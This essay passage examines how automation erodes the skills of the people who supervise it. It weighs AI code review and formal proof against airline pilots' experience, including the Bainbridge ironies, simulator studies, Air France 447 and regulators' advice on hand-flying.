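Engineers' opinions of AI often depend on which of Doctorow's programmers they resemble at the time. *The Reverse Centaur*, a blog post by an engineer, describes enjoying giving tedious tasks to Claude and Copilot, but calls reviewing code that agents have written by themselves "depressing and alienating". It compares this work to an older kind of bad job, in which one engineer is hired to be responsible for the work of cheap developers abroad.

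Another engineer, described in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, used Claude Code to build features that crashed his company's product twice. His boss said he would be fired if it happened again. He knew he should review the code carefully but found this easy to skip when everyone was trying to work ten times faster. He still calls the tools useful. His account supports the premises about blame and haste.

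People can stop checking AI's work even when nobody is rushing them. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one person told Dissanayake and colleagues. Another said that AI made work faster but their coding skills were "getting rusty". In the blog post *Guarding against reverse centaurs* (2026), a developer predicts that AI's mistakes will soon be so rare that developers can no longer spot them and are there only to take the blame. But some engineers in Agarwal and colleagues' collection say that reviewing AI code has made them better at finding subtle bugs. People with strong feelings write most of these posts, so the posts show what the work can be like but not how common each experience is.

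### If the AI does the job well

Doctorow often says that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss that it can. *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025) argues that he underrates the technology. It praises the idea of the reverse centaur but treats it as a passing stage, in which a machine does most of a job but still needs a little human help. It predicts that the job will then disappear.

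The objection has become much stronger since then. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on real paid freelance projects, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. The blanket claim that AI can't do your job is therefore out of date, though a client who used that agent would still have to check which projects it had done well.

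Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Steering can mean deciding what to build and correcting the AI along the way, which is closer to a centaur's work than approving finished code is. The figure doesn't show how much time those people had.

Most of the premises still hold if AI improves, and some get stronger. A firm has more reason to cut labour costs when the machine can do more of the work. Errors become harder for reviewers to catch as they become rarer, and programmers who seldom need to repair the AI's code get less practice at repairing it. When a serious fault gets through, the firm can still blame whoever approved the change, although fewer people will be blamed if there are fewer faults.

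Hasty review does less harm, however, when there are few faults to find. The conclusion that the public gets a worse service weakens most, but it also depends on how much more software companies produce. Suppose a company used to make 1,000 changes a month, of which 10% were faulty, and reviewers caught 60% of the faults, so 40 got through. With AI it makes 3,000 changes, only 5% are faulty, and its busier reviewers catch 40% of the faults, so 90 get through. Each change is less likely to let a fault through, but the company has more than twice as many faults to deal with. To get back to 40, it would have to reduce the share of faulty changes to about 2.2%, or restore some of the reviewers' attention.

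Doctorow's recent answers rely less on AI being bad. *Errors, Not Hallucinations* quotes a passage from his 2026 book that urges readers to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". This argument holds however good AI becomes, since a programmer with an impossible review queue has a grievance even if the code is excellent. But Software Engineering Daily's September 2026 interview, *Cory Doctorow on AI, Work, and Power*, also discusses why companies impose workflows that perform worse. That description doesn't fit very well with the company studied by He and colleagues, where engineers completed about twice as many changes without having to undo a larger share of them.

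### Letting machines do the checking

A company can also rely less on human attention. The simplest way is a **test**, which runs the program on an example and compares the result with the right answer. A test for a billing program might charge a customer £30, refund £10 and check that the balance is £20. It will catch a wrong balance in that example every time, with almost no effort, but it doesn't check cases that nobody thought to include.

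A **type checker** examines code without running it and rejects certain kinds of mistakes wherever they occur, such as adding a customer's name to a price. It can't detect when the program adds the wrong two prices.

A **formal proof** is the most thorough check. Someone writes down exactly what the program must do, in a language a computer can process, and then proves that the program does this for every possible input. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved the core of a small operating system correct. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years.

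AI can now write very long proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 34,000 hours to read it, or about 17 years of full-time work, and would presumably become less alert over that time, while Lean checks every line equally strictly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day.

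Checking proofs with Lean is the best answer to Doctorow's point about attention. The AI can make any number of plausible mistakes while it looks for a proof, because Lean will reject any argument that contains one. Mathematicians can therefore trust the result without staying vigilant or trusting the AI. Checking also costs far less than doing the work, so the firm no longer saves money by rushing the reviewer.

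Review by a second AI offers no such guarantee, though the company in He and colleagues' study used it for most of its changes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, set to high effort, approved 28 incorrect changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted fault each. They caught every textbook fault, but when the fault depended on specialist knowledge, their success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Tests written in advance caught all the faults, but the researchers had designed them to target exactly those faults, so the result shows how well tests work when somebody already knows what to check for.

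### Proving the wrong thing

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose a programmer wants a list of customers in alphabetical order and asks for a proof that the output is always sorted that way. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer can add that the output must contain the same customers as the input, but this requirement still doesn't settle whether Van Dyke belongs under V or D.

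It is fairly easy to check that a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis proves the right statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has a statement of the hypothesis that is a few lines long, and mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means. They can compare those lines and the definitions behind them with the textbook version, and check that the proof doesn't rely on any extra assumptions. Few companies could describe a billing system that precisely, and customers may change their minds about what they want when they see it working. A proof about the code also doesn't rule out errors caused by a faulty computer, or by an engineer who gives the program the wrong price list.

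Someone therefore still has to check the specification, and people aren't especially good at this either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 programmers judged assertions, which are short statements of what should be true when a program runs. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If an AI writes both the specification and the code, it may make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed.

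Still, a specification can be much shorter than the program, and it may need to change less often. A team that has stopped reading thousands of lines of code a day could spend an afternoon arguing over a page of requirements with someone who knows how refunds work. But the employer decides whether the team gets that time, and could instead ask one engineer to approve 50 specifications in a morning.

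Machine checking also doesn't replace everything people get from reading each other's code. According to *What Is Code Review For?*, finding faults is less important than introducing newcomers to a team's tools and habits. For example, a reviewer can point out that the team already has a standard way of solving a problem, which a newcomer wouldn't have thought to look for. A company that stops reviewing code by hand will have to teach newcomers these things some other way, or it may run short of people who know its software well enough to write the specifications.

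## Airline pilots and practice without the autopilot

Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems decades longer than programmers have. On a normal flight they steer by hand for a few minutes after take-off and a few before landing, and the autopilot does most of the rest. They are well paid and have no quota, and many can switch the autopilot off when conditions are good. If even they lose the ability to take over, more time and more control won't be enough to preserve other workers' skills.

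### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates most of the automation in today's cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Nobody planned these tasks as a job, and they usually consist of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

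Taking over from an automated system requires practice that the operator no longer gets. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long time spent watching a machine, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If the readings fluctuate, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they are handling it badly. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after their own has declined.

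They also know less about what is going on. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

Watching is also hard, because people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens, as Mackworth's volunteers with the clock had shown. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions as they happen.

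Bainbridge also anticipated never-skilling. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and she reported a concern that plants depended on manual skills that later operators would never acquire.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, giving them practice on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Where stopping a machine is cheap and simple, she preferred that it shut itself down, but an aircraft can't do that in flight. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

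### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at a NASA research centre in California. The pilots all worked for US airlines and had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Each flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with varying amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice.

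The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. To keep in practice, eleven of them at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on (a display that shows which way to steer). Only two ever practised with both off. Yet when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude five times in 48. With full automation they did so once, and the difference could be chance. Partial automation was sometimes worse than none. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only two of 32 when they did everything themselves.

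The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. A modern airliner has a computer that follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The researchers took the computer away and made the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill all 16 had learned but no longer practised.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
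| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no errors. Nearly all could still work the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner described keeping track of all this as "flat-out intellectual work", according to Inside Science.

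The researchers also turned off some warnings and introduced three instrument faults. In the hardest, they blocked the system that measures airspeed, so every speed display in the cockpit gave a false reading. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 still set off the stall warning, which means the wings are close to losing their lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Those who had practised handling confusing instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others.

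About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their thinking skills when they let their attention drift instead of following what the automation does. This is plausible, but weaker pilots may just be more easily distracted, and a study of 16 pilots is too small to show which explanation is right.

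Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure a loss of skill in an older experiment, published in 1971. They trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their handling skill but had become much worse at remembering procedures.

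The results on handling were less reassuring in a larger, more recent study that Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann published in 2016. In a simulator, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

### Air France 447

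On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight after a search team recovered its recorders from the Atlantic floor nearly two years later. About three and a half hours after take-off, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge.

Ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. His colleague said that they had lost the speeds and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and slowing.

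The crew only needed to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a nose angle and engine power that keep the aircraft at a safe speed whatever the displays show. Neither co-pilot called for it. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls applied full power and raised it again.

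All the speed displays worked again after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It was moving forward so slowly and falling so fast that its computers began to reject their own readings, and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as if he had done something wrong. The captain had returned by then, but none of the pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

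This is very close to what Bainbridge described. Two people who had been monitoring the autopilot had to take over without warning, at night and in turbulence, and work out what was happening while the aircraft was already climbing out of control. But the accident is better evidence of never-skilling than of decay, because neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year, but neither had practised it at high altitude.

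He also had few chances to learn it on the job. In the previous six months, he had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he steered by hand for five minutes each time, he would have had less than three hours of practice, all of it close to the ground. Pilots normally have to leave the autopilot on at cruising altitude, where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet above one another.

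Loss of skill was only part of the cause. The BEA criticised a warning that stopped during a stall and a flight director that may have shown misleading commands. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, though they had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure.

On 21 May 2026 an appeal court in Paris convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court found that they should have acted sooner on known risks, including icing and inadequate training. So this court didn't make the pilots, who died in the crash, its moral crumple zone. But each company was fined only €225,000, the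 legal maximum, and the two fines together come to less than €2,000 per death. Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to France's highest court and that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' submissions.

### Advice to switch the autopilot off

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand since January 2013, when it issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). It had found an increase in "manual handling errors", according to Flying magazine. A second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. The captain should decide when this is sensible, based on factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue. The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline has scientific evidence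 for them.

The longer guidance that followed, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), isn't binding either. But American airlines must by law train pilots in certain manoeuvres, which now include flying by hand without reliable airspeed and recovering from a stall, both of which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do.

European airlines differ widely in how much hand-flying they allow. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, some require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height. Like the FAA, EASA favours practice, but it is more cautious about extensive hand-flying with passengers on board. A pilot whose airline requires full automation is closer to a reverse centaur than one who can switch it off. Control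 does help to preserve skill here, because pilots who can't switch off the autopilot can practise only in a simulator.

There is little evidence that this advice works. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that recent practice keeps handling precise, although the long-haul and short-haul pilots they compared may have differed in other ways. Handling is also the skill that lasts best. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and follows the flight director along a route on a map practises handling but not thinking skills, because the computer still works out how to fly the route. The FAA notes that errors in manual flying during emergencies often come from weak thinking skills, and recommends practice with the flight director off as well.

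It also warns that many simulator exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. Stephen Casner and two colleagues reported in 2013 that airline pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but much less reliably when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Training can include surprise, however. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues published an experiment in which half of 20 pilots practised on varied, unpredictable problems and the other half on predictable ones. The first group coped better with an unexpected problem afterwards.

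Nobody seems to have shown that airlines with more hand-flying have fewer accidents, and crashes are too rare for an easy comparison. European airlines have different policies on hand-flying, so researchers could run a better test by giving pilots from strict and permissive airlines the same unfamiliar failure in a simulator and comparing how well they handle it.

### A much safer way to travel

Flying became far safer over the decades in which pilots handed most of the work to automation. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that from 2018 to 2022, one airline passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide. From 1968 to 1977 it had been one for every 350,000, a risk 39 times as high. Better engines, weather radar, collision warnings and training account for some of the improvement, and EASA says that automation has also "contributed substantially".

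Reliance on automation can weaken pilots' skills without making passengers less safe overall. The lost skill still matters. Accident statistics count the flights that crews failed to save, but not the ones on which a pilot took over and landed safely. If fewer pilots could do that, some of the safety gained from automation would be lost, though the overall safety record might still look excellent.

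### Cases without AI

In August 2026 Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, proposed in *The Guardian* that medical trainees should regularly work through cases without AI. *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, compares the idea to the FAA's advice. Bajaj and Sakran worry most about never-skilling, arguing that doctors who have forgotten how to reason may recover the ability but those who never learned may not. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are also introducing safeguards meant to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment.

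Practicing without automation can be riskier in medicine than in flying. On a clear day, a hand-flown approach adds almost no risk for the passengers, because a second pilot is watching and can step in. A patient whose doctor works without AI might go home with a disease that the software would have found. Hospitals can avoid this by having trainees commit to a diagnosis first and then showing them the AI's answer before anyone acts on it. The patient still benefits from the software, and the trainee learns what they missed.

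That feedback may matter as much as the practice, since regular days without AI didn't prevent the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics. Detection software could instead run silently and, before the camera leaves that part of the bowel, show the doctor what it had spotted. For diagnosis, medicine has an advantage over aviation because hospitals hold many old cases with known outcomes, which trainees can practise on without putting anyone at risk.

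### When a lost skill matters

People have given up many skills without regret. In "The Age of De-Skilling", an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2025, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that deskilling takes several forms, some of them harmless. Some old skills are worth keeping in case the technology fails. He worried most about what he called "constitutive" deskilling, the loss of capacities such as judgment, imagination and empathy, which people need every day and which make them who they are.

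Margondai and colleagues point to calculators and writing as reasons not to assume the worst. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Few people think writing has weakened the human mind, although Plato feared it would. But the calculator studies don't show that losing a skill is harmless, because the students didn't lose theirs.

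Surgery offers an example of real skill loss. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry about younger colleagues who had learned to operate through small cuts or with robots. If something went wrong, he thought, they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix it. Some 15 or 20 years later, the new technique has made that skill less necessary, because surgeons can deal with many of these complications without opening the abdomen.

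Chehade knows this only in hindsight, though, and patients bore the risk in the meantime. The skill is also still useful, since trauma surgeons like Sakran open abdomens to stop bleeding from gunshot wounds. But not every surgeon needs to be good at it if one who is can reach the operating theatre in time. A profession can often let most of its members lose a skill and pay a few specialists to keep it. Airlines can't do this with a skill that a crew may need within a minute over the middle of an ocean.

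### The price of practice

Practice is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks on average. The harm it prevents depends on how often the machine fails and how much worse an unpractised person would handle the failure.

A hypothetical airline makes a million flights a year. On two of them, the automation fails and the crew must cope without it. Crews without practice crash in one of every 100 such failures, and crews with practice in one of every 500. If a crash does $2 billion of harm, including the lives lost, practice prevents $32 million of harm in an average year. Extra simulator sessions for the airline's 10,000 pilots cost $1,000 per pilot, or $10 million in total, so the airline should pay for them. The table shows how this changes if the automation improves.

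| Invented case | Failures a year | Unpractised crews crash in | Practised crews crash in | Harm prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's automation | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | $32 million |
| Failures ten times rarer | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | $3.2 million |
| Rarer failures and rustier crews | 0.2 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 500 | $15.2 million |

In the second case, the sessions cost more than they save, and the airline could reasonably let pilots lose the skill. In the third, unpractised crews have also become worse at handling failures because they see so few, so the sessions again save more than they cost. Bainbridge's last irony therefore holds only if skill fades enough to offset the machine's greater reliability.

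Where pilots practise also matters. If they practised on 100,000 passenger flights a year instead, and flying by hand added a one-in-five-million risk of a crash to each, the practice would do $40 million of harm a year, more than it prevents even with today's automation. An added risk that small would be almost impossible to detect, which is a good reason for EASA's caution and for practising the most dangerous failures in a simulator.

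An airline can count failures and knows what its simulators cost. It is much less sure how many crashes practice prevents, because pilots who do well in a familiar exercise may not do well in a real emergency. To find out, it would have to surprise practised and unpractised crews with failures that neither had seen.
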